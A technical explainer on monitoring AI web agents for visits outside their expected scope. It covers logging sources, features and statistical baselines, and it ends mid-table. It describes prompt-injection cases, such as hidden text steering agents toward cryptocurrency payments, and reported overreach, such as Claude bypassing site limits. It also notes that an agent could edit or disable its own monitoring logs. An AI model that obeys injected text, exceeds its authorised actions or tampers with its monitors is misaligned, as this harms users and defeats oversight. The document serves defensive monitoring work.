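# Detecting when an AI web agent visits sites outside its expected scope

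## Web agents, their scope and what counts as a deviation

A web agent is an AI system that opens web pages, clicks, types and submits forms to carry out a task that someone has described in ordinary language. Software gives a large language model the current page, the model chooses an action, and the browser performs it. The cycle repeats with the resulting page until the task ends or the model stops without finishing it. According to web.dev's *Introduction to agents*, the model can receive the page either as a picture of what a person would see or as the DOM, the browser's internal tree of the page's text and elements. Google has built such an agent into its Chrome browser, and Anthropic offers one as a browser extension, Claude in Chrome.

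Because the agent chooses which pages to visit, it can visit sites, or take actions on them, that neither the user nor the company running it intended. Detecting such visits means recording the agent's browsing and comparing it with a description of the expected browsing.

Browsers isolate content from different origins. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web address, so a shop's main site and its separate payment host count as two. A web agent works across origins as part of its job. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. Parker warns that if an attacker gained control of an agent that could visit any site, the browser's isolation would no longer protect the sites where the user is logged in.

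A visit is one page load or one action on a page, with its address, time and cause (a link, a redirect or an address the agent typed). A session is the ordered sequence of visits an agent makes for one task, and a trace is the record of a session. Most current agents work through clicks and keystrokes, which *Position* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes as difficult to verify. In a record of clicks alone, a click that enlarges a photograph looks much like one that places an order.

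As a hypothetical but ordinary example, a company uses a web agent to buy supplies. Employees send it requests such as "forty boxes of nitrile gloves, size M, by Friday". For each request, the agent logs in to suppliers' sites, compares prices and delivery dates, fills a cart and places the order. It runs 1,000 sessions a day with about 40 visits each, or 40,000 visits in total, most of them to about 30 supplier sites. A person who spent ten seconds on each visit would need 111 hours to review one day's visits.

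### Where the scope comes from

The operating scope is the set of sites and kinds of action that the task and the operator's rules permit. The operator is whoever deploys the agent. The purchasing company's rules let its agent read any public product page but order only from approved suppliers. The task narrows the scope further, so ordering a laptop from an approved supplier is out of scope in the session about gloves, though it would be allowed in a session about laptops.

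In a real product, scope has several layers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a manual mode, in the extension's older side panel, where Claude drafts a plan listing the websites it intends to use. The user approves the plan and must separately approve any further site. Users can also grant a site standing permission, or permission for a single action. An organisation's administrators can set an allowlist (the only sites Claude may open) and a blocklist that overrides users' permissions. Anthropic advises them to start with a restrictive allowlist and widen it over time. Some actions, such as entering sensitive information into a page, need explicit permission in every mode. Others, including creating accounts and making purchases, are prohibited, so nobody could run the purchasing agent on this extension.

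Often, though, no list of sites exists. In the newer side panel, Claude makes no plan in advance, and by default it reviews its own actions for safety and continues without asking. A monitor can then compare the trace only with the request itself and the administrators' lists. Some systems instead work out the relevant sites from the task, as Parker describes for Chrome.

People approve many agent actions that they never asked for, so a user's approval does not establish that an action was in scope. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Some participants reviewed each action as it came, some left the review to a model, and some wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of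 consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The rule-writers blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who reviewed each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them at the moment of action. In that group, 148 out-of-scope actions went through, about 60% of those attempted, and a human had approved 133 of them. The simulated day was not a browsing session, but a web agent's trace full of approvals is likewise weak evidence that the agent stayed within its task.

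### Three ways to leave it

An agent leaves its scope because a page has hijacked it, it has overreached on its own, or someone has misconfigured its environment.

Attackers hijack an agent through prompt injection, which is text in a page or other content that makes the agent follow their instructions instead of the user's. This is possible because the model receives the user's request and the page's contents as the same kind of input and has to work out which to obey. In explaining its browser agent's defences, Anthropic counts every webpage, embedded document, advertisement and script as a possible carrier. Prompt injection is a particular concern for the purchasing agent. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

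*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses that confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser never displays, such as comments and metadata, where a person watching the agent would not see them. Many were unrelated to theft, and some came from site owners who only wanted to keep AI systems away from their content. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, the models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time, and that rate was among smaller models reading plain text. The newest large models do better still. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's tests of its model Opus 5 recorded no successful attack on browser agents in 129 scenarios, though in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers still succeeded 2.0% of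 the time after 15 attempts. Google scanned successive archives of the public web and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

Overreach needs no attacker. The agent takes a step that would help with the task, or seems to, and that nobody authorised. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports a case on the live web, in which Claude submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions. The most careful definition comes from work on coding agents, which operate on files and not on web pages. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, call an operation *op* overeager when

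*op* ∉ *A* and (*W*(*op*) ≠ ∅ or *R*(*op*) ∩ *S* ≠ ∅).

Here *A* is the set of actions that the request authorises, explicitly or implicitly, *W*(*op*) is whatever the operation changes, *R*(*op*) is whatever it reads, and *S* is a predefined list of sensitive material. An action is therefore overeager if it was unauthorised and either changed something or read something sensitive. On the web, placing an order or submitting a form is a change, and opening a page of payroll data is a sensitive read. A stray visit to a public page outside the task meets only the condition *op* ∉ *A*, so it is out of scope but not overeager. A detector of out-of-scope visits will flag many such visits.

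Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 trials on harmless requests. Three products that go ahead by default overreached in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model inside it. A fourth, OpenHands, which stops to ask, overreached in 0.2% to 4.5%. On matched scenarios, the coding agent Claude Code never overreached when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, but overreached in 17.1% of runs when the researchers deleted that passage. More capable models do not necessarily overreach more. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) tested two Claude models on security tasks that agents could finish only by breaking the stated limits, and the more capable model kept to its scope far more often.

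Because of a misconfiguration, an agent may follow its instructions exactly and still reach sites or systems it should not. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems, and attributes them to a faulty setting in an outside company's test environment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the models' instructions had described a simulation without internet access. The purchasing company could cause a similar problem by pointing a test copy of its agent at the suppliers' live sites. The agent would place its practice orders as instructed, and the suppliers would deliver real gloves.

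The cause of a deviation affects where it appears in a trace. An injected session tends to change at one page, after which the visits serve the attacker instead of the user's task. Overreach has no such page, so the sign to look for is a step that goes beyond the request. A misconfiguration may affect every session from the first day, in which case comparison with earlier sessions won't reveal it.

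### Rules, signatures and anomalies

The simplest way to catch an out-of-scope visit is a fixed rule, which allows or denies visits according to a condition set in advance. One example is an allowlist of 30 suppliers. Another is Chrome's list of sensitive sites, such as banks, which the agent may open only after the user confirms. Fixed rules need few resources and are predictable. But the allowlist would stop the purchasing agent from reading a new supplier's catalogue, even though the company wants it to, and would allow any action on the 30 suppliers' sites.

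A signature is a pattern taken from known attacks. Google began its scan by searching archived pages for signatures of prompt injection, such as the phrase "if you are an AI". Most of the hits were harmless research papers, security articles and teaching material that quoted the phrases to discuss them. Google had to add a language model to sort the hits by intent, and then human reviewers, and it concedes that the search might still miss uncommon wordings. Signatures are also of little use against overreach or misconfiguration, where there is no attack text to match.

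Anomaly detection compares an agent's browsing with a baseline, which is a model of its normal browsing. Each new visit or session gets an anomaly score that measures how far it departs from the baseline, and the system raises an alert when the score passes a chosen threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions that raise an alert, and the detection rate is the share of out-of-scope sessions that do. This method can detect attacks that nobody has seen before, but an alert shows only that the agent's browsing differed from the baseline.

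In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, based on the hypothesis that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using the system abnormally, so intrusions should be detectable in the system's records. Denning's model has subjects (users and the programs acting for them), objects (files, programs, devices) and an audit record for each action of a subject on an object. It builds statistical profiles of normal behaviour from these records and flags an anomaly when new activity departs from a profile. For instance, an intruder using a stolen password might log in at an unusual time or from an unusual place. The model transfers easily to web agents because it does not depend on any particular machine, weakness or type of intrusion. The agent is the subject, the sites are the objects, the trace provides the audit records and the baseline is the profile.

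Judging behavior against past habits suited an office worker in 1987, but it transfers badly to the purchasing agent, which gets a new task a thousand times a day. What is normal in one session may be absurd in the next. *Trajectory Guard* (2026), a detector for the action sequences of AI agents, ran into this difficulty when it first treated anomalies as outliers. It turned each step into a list of numbers, averaged the steps of a trace, and looked for averages far from the rest. This failed because averaging diluted the few bad steps among the many good ones, and the F1 score (a single figure between 0 and 1 that combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are correct) stayed below 0.70. Scoring the mismatch between the trace and its own task raised F1 to about 0.82, though the method remained brittle and ignored the order of the steps. *Trajectory Guard* examined general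 action sequences rather than page visits, but the distinction between an outlier and a mismatch with the task fits the purchasing agent well. A checkout full of laptops is a glaring mismatch with a request for gloves, even though it is no outlier among the agent's thousand sessions.

Detection is hard to evaluate because few datasets of agent traces include both normal and anomalous behaviour. *TrajAD* (2026), a detector designed to halt an agent before its next step, works around this shortage by adding errors to correct traces. Results on these artificial anomalies may overstate or understate a detector's performance, depending on how closely the altered traces resemble real failures.

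### Unusual and harmful are different properties

Denning's hypothesis is that misuse looks unusual. This holds only some of the time, and it does not imply that unusual behavior is misuse. The purchasing agent's work includes both harmful and harmless actions, and some of each look unusual while others look normal.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | The agent checks the price of gloves at a supplier it uses every day. | An instruction planted in a product review makes the agent send an order from a familiar supplier to a stranger's address. |
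| **Unusual** | The agent opens the catalogue of a new supplier for the first time. | Hidden text on a page leads the agent to a cryptocurrency payment site it has never opened, and it pays. |

A detector that scores sites by how unfamiliar they are handles the price check and the cryptocurrency payment correctly, but it raises a false alert on one of the remaining cases and misses the other. The false alert is for the new supplier's catalogue, which the company's rules allow the agent to visit. A buyer who wants better prices would welcome more visits like it. Raising the alert threshold reduces these false alerts but also causes the detector to miss milder cases of real trouble.

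No threshold can catch the hijacked order if the score depends only on which sites the agent visits. The session goes from search page to product page to cart to checkout on a site the agent uses daily, and its list of URLs can be identical to that of a legitimate session. Only the delivery address entered in a form differs. A monitor could catch this only if the trace recorded that address and something compared it with the one in the employee's request.

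## Recording what an agent does on the web

When the purchasing agent places an order, the model sends a command to the agent framework, the program that runs the model and carries out its commands. The framework passes the command to the browser, which looks up the network address of the supplier's server and sends the server a request, perhaps through a company proxy. Each step can leave a record, and the records differ in how much they contain and how easily the agent could change them.

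### The browser

The browser has the most complete record of page visits. Chrome's *browser.webNavigation* describes an interface that gives an extension each navigation's address, time, frame and cause. The causes include a link, a typed address, a form submission and a frame that loaded automatically. Extra labels mark redirects and use of the address bar, but Firefox does not support many of them, according to Mozilla's *webNavigation.TransitionQualifier*. The categories are also designed for a person at a keyboard, whereas an agent framework can open an address with a command. A monitor should therefore check the framework's own trace to establish that the model wrote an address.

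Chrome's developer tools provide a finer record that covers individual requests. According to the protocol file published by Chromium (2017), the open-source project behind Chrome, the record of a request includes the address, the method (GET to fetch something, POST to submit something), the data sent, the type of resource, and whether the page's code or a script triggered the request. Very long data may be missing.

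An agent's HTTP requests reveal more about what it is doing than its clicks do. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, built a Chrome extension that checks an agent's requests against a policy. On Amazon, for example, a GET request for the cart page views the cart, and a POST request to the place-order path buys its contents. But requests omit some information. Amazon's cart total appears only on the page, so the extension has to copy it before the browser leaves that page.

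Whether the agent could alter this record depends on what else it can do. Meng and colleagues assume that the agent can act only inside web pages, with no access to browser settings, local files or developer tools, and that no other extension interferes. An agent that can also use a command line on the same machine might be able to switch the extension off or edit its log.

### The framework's trace

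The framework's trace contains the employee's request, the pages as the model received them, and the model's commands, so it is the best evidence of why a visit happened. It is weaker evidence of what each command caused, since an entry may read "click element 14" without recording the two redirects that followed.

The framework's trace also leaves out whatever happens outside the framework's own tools. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single shell command can bypass it. Because the framework runs on the agent's side, an agent with access to its files could also change the trace, unless the framework immediately sends each entry to another machine.

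*AgentSight* records the agent's activity from inside the operating system. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, safety-checked programs in the kernel, to read the agent's exchanges with its model unencrypted and to log the program launches, file accesses and network connections that follow. Zheng and colleagues describe these recording points as tamper-proof, but this can be true only while the agent lacks administrator rights on the machine. The tool slowed three programming tasks by an average of 2.9%. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured slowdowns of 4.5% to 8.0% for a similar tool that traces an action's origin further.

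Both tools were built for coding agents, and neither study tested web browsing. A log of system calls shows that the browser connected to a server, but not which page it opened.

### Proxies, DNS and network logs

A proxy is a server that relays the agent's web traffic. For an encrypted connection, it normally records the host name, the time and the amount of data. It can record URL paths and form contents only if the company configures it to decrypt the traffic and the browser trusts the proxy's certificate.

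DNS, the service that translates host names into network addresses, produces logs that list only names and times. Browsers remember recent answers, so ten visits to the same site may leave one entry. Network flow logs list only numerical addresses and traffic volumes, and an address may not identify the site because unrelated sites often share one. Network equipment can often read the host name from the opening message of an encrypted connection, but a newer feature, Encrypted ClientHello, hides it. Chromium includes a field that records whether a connection used this feature.

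The main reason to keep a log on a machine the agent has no access to is that the agent cannot edit it. However, traffic that does not pass through that machine leaves no entry in the log. The purchasing company could sensibly use the browser's record for detail and the proxy's log to check it. If a host appears in the proxy's log but not in the browser's record, either the browser's record is incomplete or something other than the browser made the connection.

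### From a raw session to features

A detector needs features, which are properties of each visit that it can count or compare. The example below is part of an invented session for the glove order, as the browser might record it. All the addresses use https and port 443.

| Time (s) | Request | Cause | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | GET `www.medsupply.example/login` | Framework command | None |
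| 5.8 | POST `www.medsupply.example/login` | Form submission | User name, password |
| 6.1 | GET `www.medsupply.example/account` | Server redirect | None |
| 6.4 | GET `ads.adnet.example/frame` | Automatic subframe | None |
| 6.5 | GET `img.cdnhost.example/logo.png` | Image in the page | None |
| 14.2 | GET `www.medsupply.example/search?q=nitrile+gloves` | Form submission | Search words |
| 22.9 | GET `www.medsupply.example/item/48213` | Link | None |
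| 31.0 | POST `www.medsupply.example/cart` | Script, after a click | Item number, quantity 40 |
| 43.7 | GET `pay.medsupply.example/checkout` | Link | None |
| 58.3 | POST `pay.medsupply.example/order` | Form submission | Delivery address, order reference |

The monitor first groups the ten requests into seven visits. It excludes the advertisement and the logo, which the agent did not ask for, and counts the login and the redirect that followed it as one visit.

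Next it extracts the origin and the registrable domain from each address. The registrable domain is the part of the name that an organisation registers. `www.medsupply.example` and `pay.medsupply.example` have different origins but the same registrable domain, `medsupply.example`. Browsers find the registrable domain using a maintained list of endings such as `co.uk`, because taking the last two parts of a British company's address could return only `co.uk` and group thousands of companies together.

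The site category comes from a table that the company keeps, with categories such as approved supplier, other supplier, search engine, webmail and unknown. Recording the category makes the first visit to a supplier's catalogue resemble earlier visits to other catalogues, even though the domain is new.

A request's method and path mostly indicate the kind of action (read, type, submit, download or log in). GET usually means reading and POST usually means submitting, but some sites run searches through POST. Meng and colleagues propose that each site publish a list matching its requests to named actions. They wrote one by hand for 51 functions of GitLab, a site for managing software projects. Until suppliers publish these lists, the purchasing company would have to write them itself for about 30 sites. Text typed into a form usually produces no request until the agent submits it, but the framework's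 trace records the typing.

Finding the cause of a visit also requires both records. If the model wrote the address, the monitor can search for it in the employee's request and the earlier pages. An address that appears only in the text of a product review is more worrying than one from the request. The monitor should still check the destination as well as the cause. When Meng and colleagues stopped an agent from opening a site directly, it reached the site through a search engine instead.

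The most useful timing measurement is usually the gap since the previous visit. Chrome guarantees that its navigation timestamps are consistent with one another, but not that they match the extension's clock, so matching them to a proxy log to the millisecond is unreliable.

Because the data the agent sends includes passwords, the monitor can store the names of the form fields and drop most of the contents. For the delivery address, it can store a keyed hash, a short code computed from the text with a secret key, and compare it with the hash of the address in the employee's request. The monitor must first put both addresses into the same format, because "Street" and "St." give different hashes.

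The last visit in the session then looks like this:

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Path | `/order` |
| Origin | https, `pay.medsupply.example`, port 443 |
| Registrable domain | `medsupply.example` |
| Site category | Approved supplier |
| Kind of action | Submit (places an order) |
| Cause | Form submission, after a click by the model |
| Time since previous visit | 14.6 seconds |
| Data sent | Delivery address, order reference |
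| Delivery address matches the request | Yes |

### Domain or full path

How much of the address the monitor keeps limits what any later detector can find, however good its scoring.

| What the record keeps | What the session becomes | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Registrable domain | `medsupply.example`, seven times | A visit to an unexpected company's site |
| Origin | Five visits to the shop, two to its payment host | A payment step in a session that should only compare prices |
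| Method and path | Log in, search, view item, add to cart, check out, order | An order placed without a search, or two orders where one was requested |
| Method, path and data sent | The same, with quantity and delivery address | Four hundred boxes, or a stranger's address |

The difference is largest on sites that offer many functions under one domain. On GitLab, reading a colleague's bug report and adding an SSH key, which lets its holder connect to the account, happen on the same domain. Meng and colleagues use adding an SSH key as an example of an action that the method and path identify exactly.

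When full paths are recorded, nearly all of them are new. A supplier with 50,000 products has 50,000 item pages, and a detector that treats each as a separate place would find something unfamiliar in most sessions. The usual remedy is to replace the variable parts with a wildcard, so that `/item/48213` becomes `/item/*`. If the pattern is too broad, it merges actions that should be recorded separately. On a site that keeps both settings and order history under `/account`, the pattern `/account/*` would cover both reading past orders and changing the password.

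### Noise from the page itself

The page, rather than the agent, determines most of what a browser loads. In the short session above, the browser contacted three registrable domains, but the agent chose only one of them. When Meng and colleagues wrote a policy for Amazon, they had to allow two hosts for images and other media, Amazon's advertising system, and one further Amazon domain. A monitor that counts every contacted domain as a visit will raise frequent false alarms about advertising companies.

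The browser's record contains most of what is needed to separate pages the agent opened from content that loaded automatically. Chrome gives the main frame of a page the number 0 and any frame inside it a positive number, and it labels frames that loaded automatically. The developer tools also mark requests that are related to advertising or belong to the same site as the main page, although both flags are experimental. A proxy's log has no frame numbers, so an advertisement in it can look much like a page the agent opened.

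It is safer to keep requests outside the main frame, attached to the visit that caused them and scored separately, than to discard them. Many shops put the card form in a frame that belongs to a payment company, and a third-party request can send data from the page to an outside server.

Redirects need similar treatment. One click on a search result may pass through two tracking hosts before it reaches the supplier's site. In Chrome DevTools' *Network Domain*, the record of a redirected request includes the response that redirected it, so a monitor can rebuild the chain. It can then count one visit, at the final address, and keep the intermediate hosts as a feature. Keeping them preserves the evidence when a link on an approved site leads somewhere unexpected.

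Navigation events and proxy logs do not always match the pages an agent opens. Chrome may load a page in advance that the agent never opens, which produces navigation events for an invisible tab. A page restored from the browser's memory may need no new request, in which case the proxy records nothing. Many modern sites also change the address and contents without loading a new page, and Chrome reports this as a separate kind of event that a monitor must subscribe to.

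### Tying traffic to one agent

A record is of little use if nobody can tell which agent produced it. In *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that a software company's security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team may have such an agent's network traffic and still be unable to identify the agent, particularly if another process created it for a single job.

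Timestamps are a poor way to tell which session a visit belongs to when many sessions run at once. Suppose the purchasing agent's 40,000 daily visits all come from one machine, at random moments over eight hours, or about 1.4 visits a second. The chance that a given visit is followed by another within half a second is then 1 − e<sup>−0.69</sup>, or about 50%.

*AgentSight* links a model's response to the action it triggered partly by timing, using a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. It also tracks which program started which and searches the system calls that follow for text from the response, such as a web address. Bao and colleagues object that such matching fails when an action happens hours later or in a program that the agent did not start. *AgentLoupe* instead gives each exchange with the model an identifier, which the kernel passes on to the programs, files and connections that the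 exchange affects. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often these labels end up on the wrong activity.

The purchasing company starts every session itself, so it can give each one a fresh browser profile and its own proxy password, and write the session's number into every record. This is easier than working out afterwards which records belong to which session, which is necessary mainly for agents that someone else started.

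### Recognising an agent from its behaviour

Two 2026 studies examined whether an agent's behaviour on a page reveals which agent it is. This matters because a baseline built from one agent may not fit another if their behaviour differs a great deal.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website and had seven agent products, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, book a flight, shop and post in a forum. Each product made about 1,000 attempts, and 56 students did the same tasks for comparison. A script on the pages recorded typing, scrolling, mouse movement and browser properties such as screen size and fonts. The researchers then trained a classifier to identify the visitor.

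Detection based on behaviour alone reached an F1 score of 0.999. Browser properties alone gave about 0.8, partly because three products running on the same computer looked identical. The behavioural differences were crude. Agents' pointers jumped straight to each target, whereas people's moved across the page, and some agents pasted text while others typed at inhuman speed.

The near-perfect score depended on training the classifier on the same tasks it was tested on. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the remaining one, the behavioural score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding the browser properties raised it to at least 0.93. The classifier could also choose only among these seven products and the students, so it could not recognise an eighth product as new.

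Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tried to identify which model an agent used. They ran 14 models through the same framework on 1,050 tasks that involved answering questions on Wikipedia or choosing products on Amazon. From the events on each page they computed 41 features, such as the average time between clicks, the depth of scrolling and the share of clicks that landed on links. The average F1 score over all 14 models was 73% to 79%, depending on the task set, compared with about 7% for guessing. The paper's headline F1 of 96% is for one model on one set of questions. The average score was 27% after 10 events and 72% after 100.

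The more useful results for building baselines are the failures:

| What changed between training and testing | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (14 models) | 73–79% |
| The task, on the same website | 41–56% |
| The website | 26–30% |
| The agent framework (6 models, guessing gives 17%) | 10–21% |

Training the classifier on both frameworks together restored the score to 74–81%. In a test with four models, telling the agents to follow a fixed browsing procedure also cut the score, from 92% to 44%. It rose again after the researchers retrained the classifier on the new traces.

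Labelling a baseline with only the model's name is therefore not enough. The purchasing company should also record the framework, the version of the instructions and the kind of site, and expect to collect new traces when any of them changes. This applies most to timing and clicking patterns, which the two studies measured. The list of supplier sites that the agent visits may well stay the same when the framework changes.

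Recognising the agent also does not show that it is staying within its scope. A hijacked agent still runs the same model in the same framework, and it probably types and scrolls as before. Neither study tested hijacked sessions. These features could still reveal a substitution, such as a person or a different agent using the purchasing agent's account.

### A proposed format for agent events

Records from different frameworks are hard to combine if each framework uses its own format. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft comes from one company, CyberSecAI Ltd, and is not an adopted standard. It is dated 15 April 2026 and was set to expire on 17 October.

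Each event is a short structured record. The glove order could look like this, with the long codes cut short:

```
{
  "aeba": "1.0",
  "id": "5d0c71e2-...",
  "agentId": "agent:purchasing-01",
  "hostRuntimeId": "host:browser-pool-3",
  "ts": 1796115658,
  "seq": 271407,
  "prevHash": "9b1e04c7...",
  "type": "tool.call",
  "category": "tool",
  "payload": {
    "toolName": "browser_submit",
    "sessionId": "gloves-0412",
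    "origin": "pay.medsupply.example",
    "path": "/order",
    "outcome": "allowed"
  }
}
```

The fields outside the payload are mandatory. `seq` goes up by one with each of the agent's events, and `prevHash` is a hash of the previous event, so the events form a chain:

prevHash<sub>*n*</sub> = SHA-256(event<sub>*n*−1</sub>).

If someone deletes or edits an event, the next event's `prevHash` no longer matches. A digital signature on each event ties it to a registered key. These measures protect a signed record but cannot show that it was true to begin with. Sharif allows agents to sign their own events, but for a web agent that might be hijacked, the software around the agent should hold the key.

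The format would need additions to suit browsing. Its eight event categories include tool use, payments and software deployment, but not page visits. A visit would have to go under "tool", as in the example above, or under "custom". The example's field names for the address and path are invented because the draft defines none. The format also has no mandatory session field, so events from concurrent sessions under one agent identifier would mix in a single chain. It records times in whole seconds, which is too coarse for the timing features that Lugoloobi and colleagues used.

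The same gap affects the draft's baselines, which track quantities such as event rate, category mix and the number of different tools used. Nearly everything a web agent does would count as a call to the same few browser tools, so a session at an approved supplier and one at an unknown payment site could produce the same figures unless the operator added the sites visited to the baseline.

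## Building a baseline from past visits

A baseline built from past visits estimates, sometimes only roughly, how likely the agent is to make a given visit during normal work. It can be as simple as a list of visited sites or as detailed as a model of whole sessions. More detailed baselines detect more kinds of deviation but need more data.

Suppose the purchasing company has a record of one ordinary day and has checked it for out-of-scope visits. The record contains 1,000 sessions and 40,000 visits to 400 sites, counting each registrable domain as one site. The 30 approved suppliers account for 37,000 of the visits. Among the other sites, 200 appear once, 60 twice and 25 three times.

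### A list of sites seen before

The simplest baseline is the list of these 400 sites. A visit to a listed site scores 0, and a visit to any other site scores 1 and raises an alert. Unlike an allowlist of permitted sites, this list records where the agent has gone, including any harmless site it once opened by mistake.

The record also gives an estimate of how many alerts to expect. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, is

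*M*<sub>0</sub> = Φ<sub>1</sub> / *n*,

where *M*<sub>0</sub> is the probability that the next visit goes to a site never seen before, Φ<sub>1</sub> is the number of sites seen exactly once, and *n* is the number of visits. For the purchasing agent it is 200 / 40,000, or 0.5%. To see why this works, take each of the 40,000 visits in turn and pretend that it came last. It would have been a visit to a new site only if the site appeared nowhere else in the record, which is true of exactly 200 visits.

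At 0.5%, the next day's 40,000 visits would include about 200 to unlisted sites, even if nothing went wrong. Some of those visits would go to the same new site. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give a related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimate, for the number of different new sites:

*U* = *t*Φ<sub>1</sub> − *t*<sup>2</sup>Φ<sub>2</sub> + *t*<sup>3</sup>Φ<sub>3</sub> − …

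Here Φ<sub>2</sub> and Φ<sub>3</sub> are the numbers of sites seen exactly two and exactly three times, and *t* is the length of the future period divided by the length of the record. For one more day, *t* is 1 and the estimate is 200 − 60 + 25, or about 165 sites if the later terms roughly cancel. The formula can become unstable when *t* is greater than 1, so one day's record is a poor basis for forecasting a month.

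Both formulas assume that visits are independent, but they aren't. An agent that finds a new supplier usually reads several of its pages. The site might then appear five times in the record, all from one session, so the formula would not count it as a site seen once. The 0.5% is therefore probably too low. The company can correct for this by counting each site once per session. If 300 sites each appeared in only one of 1,000 sessions, the next session would open an average of 0.3 new sites (300 / 1,000).

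### How often the agent visits each site

A list treats a supplier with 6,000 visits and a site with one visit alike. A frequency baseline instead gives every site a probability:

*P*(*s*) = (*c*<sub>*s*</sub> + α) / (*n* + α*K*),

where *c*<sub>*s*</sub> is the number of past visits to site *s*. The constant α is a small number added to every count, a technique known as smoothing. *K* is the number of possible outcomes, in this case 401: the 400 known sites and one shared entry for everything new. The anomaly score is −log<sub>2</sub> *P*(*s*), so each additional point means that the visit is half as likely. With α = 1, the scores are:

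| Site | Past visits | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `medsupply.example` | 6,000 | 14.9% | 2.8 |
| A courier's tracking site | 40 | 0.10% | 9.9 |
| A site seen once | 1 | 0.005% | 14.3 |
| A site never seen | 0 | 0.0025% | 15.3 |

Without smoothing, a new site would have a probability of zero and an infinite score. But the choice of α is arbitrary, and it matters most for the rare sites that a monitor is meant to detect. With α = 1, all new sites together get a probability of 0.0025%, about 1/200 of the Good-Turing estimate.

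The company could instead reserve 0.5% of the probability for new sites, but it would have to divide that share among them. Otherwise a new site would score only 7.6, less than the courier's site that the agent opens 40 times a day. If the company guesses that 1,000 sites remain unseen, each gets 0.0005% and scores 17.6.

A threshold of 15 on the scores in the table flags only new sites, just as the list does. Lowering it to 14 also flags sites seen once. By the Good-Turing method, the probability that the next visit goes to a site seen exactly once is 2Φ<sub>2</sub> / *n*, or 0.3%, so the lower threshold adds about 120 alerts a day.

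Visit frequency is a poor guide to risk for both rarely and frequently visited sites. A small approved supplier that the agent uses twice a year looks as suspicious as a site outside its expected scope. An order from `medsupply.example`, which the agent visits often, to a stranger's address gets the same score as any other visit there, 2.8.

### The order of steps

A Markov chain is a model in which the probability of the next step depends only on the current step. If each step combines a type of site with an action, the chain can include separate probabilities for reading an unfamiliar site and for submitting a form there.

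Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, build such a chain for other kinds of agent, estimating each probability as

*P*(*j* | *i*) = (*n*<sub>*ij*</sub> + α) / (*n*<sub>*i*</sub> + *k*<sub>*i*</sub>α).

Here *n*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the number of times step *j* followed step *i*, *n*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of times any step followed *i*, and *k*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of different steps that could follow *i*. Steps that cannot follow *i* get a probability of zero, and α is 1.

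The table shows the results of this formula for the purchasing agent's day. "Cart" includes checkout pages, and "elsewhere" means any site that is not an approved supplier. For example, the agent read a page elsewhere 2,980 times, and in 20 of those cases its next step was to submit a form elsewhere. With seven possible next steps, the probability of that step is (20 + 1) / (2,980 + 7), or 0.7%.

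| Current step | Log in | Read | Cart | Order | Read elsewhere | Submit elsewhere | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Log in** | 49.9% | 49.9% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| **Read** | 3.1% | 87.7% | 4.4% | <0.1% | 4.6% | <0.1% | 0.3% |
| **Cart** | <0.1% | 12.4% | 47.9% | 39.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.4% |
| **Order** | 0.1% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 91.3% |
| **Read elsewhere** | 6.7% | 41.9% | <0.1% | <0.1% | 50.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
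| **Submit elsewhere** | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 77.8% | 3.7% | 3.7% |

A session's score is the sum of −log<sub>2</sub> *P* over its steps. The normal session is the seven-visit glove order described earlier. In the deviant session, hidden text on a supplier's page sends the agent to a payment site, where it submits two forms.

| Normal session | Score | Deviant session | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
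| Log in → Log in | 1.00 | Log in → Log in | 1.00 |
| Log in → Read | 1.00 | Log in → Read | 1.00 |
| Read → Read | 0.19 | Read → Read | 0.19 |
| Read → Cart | 4.50 | Read → Read elsewhere | 4.44 |
| Cart → Cart | 1.06 | Read elsewhere → Submit elsewhere | 7.15 |
| Cart → Order | 1.35 | Submit elsewhere → Submit elsewhere | 4.75 |
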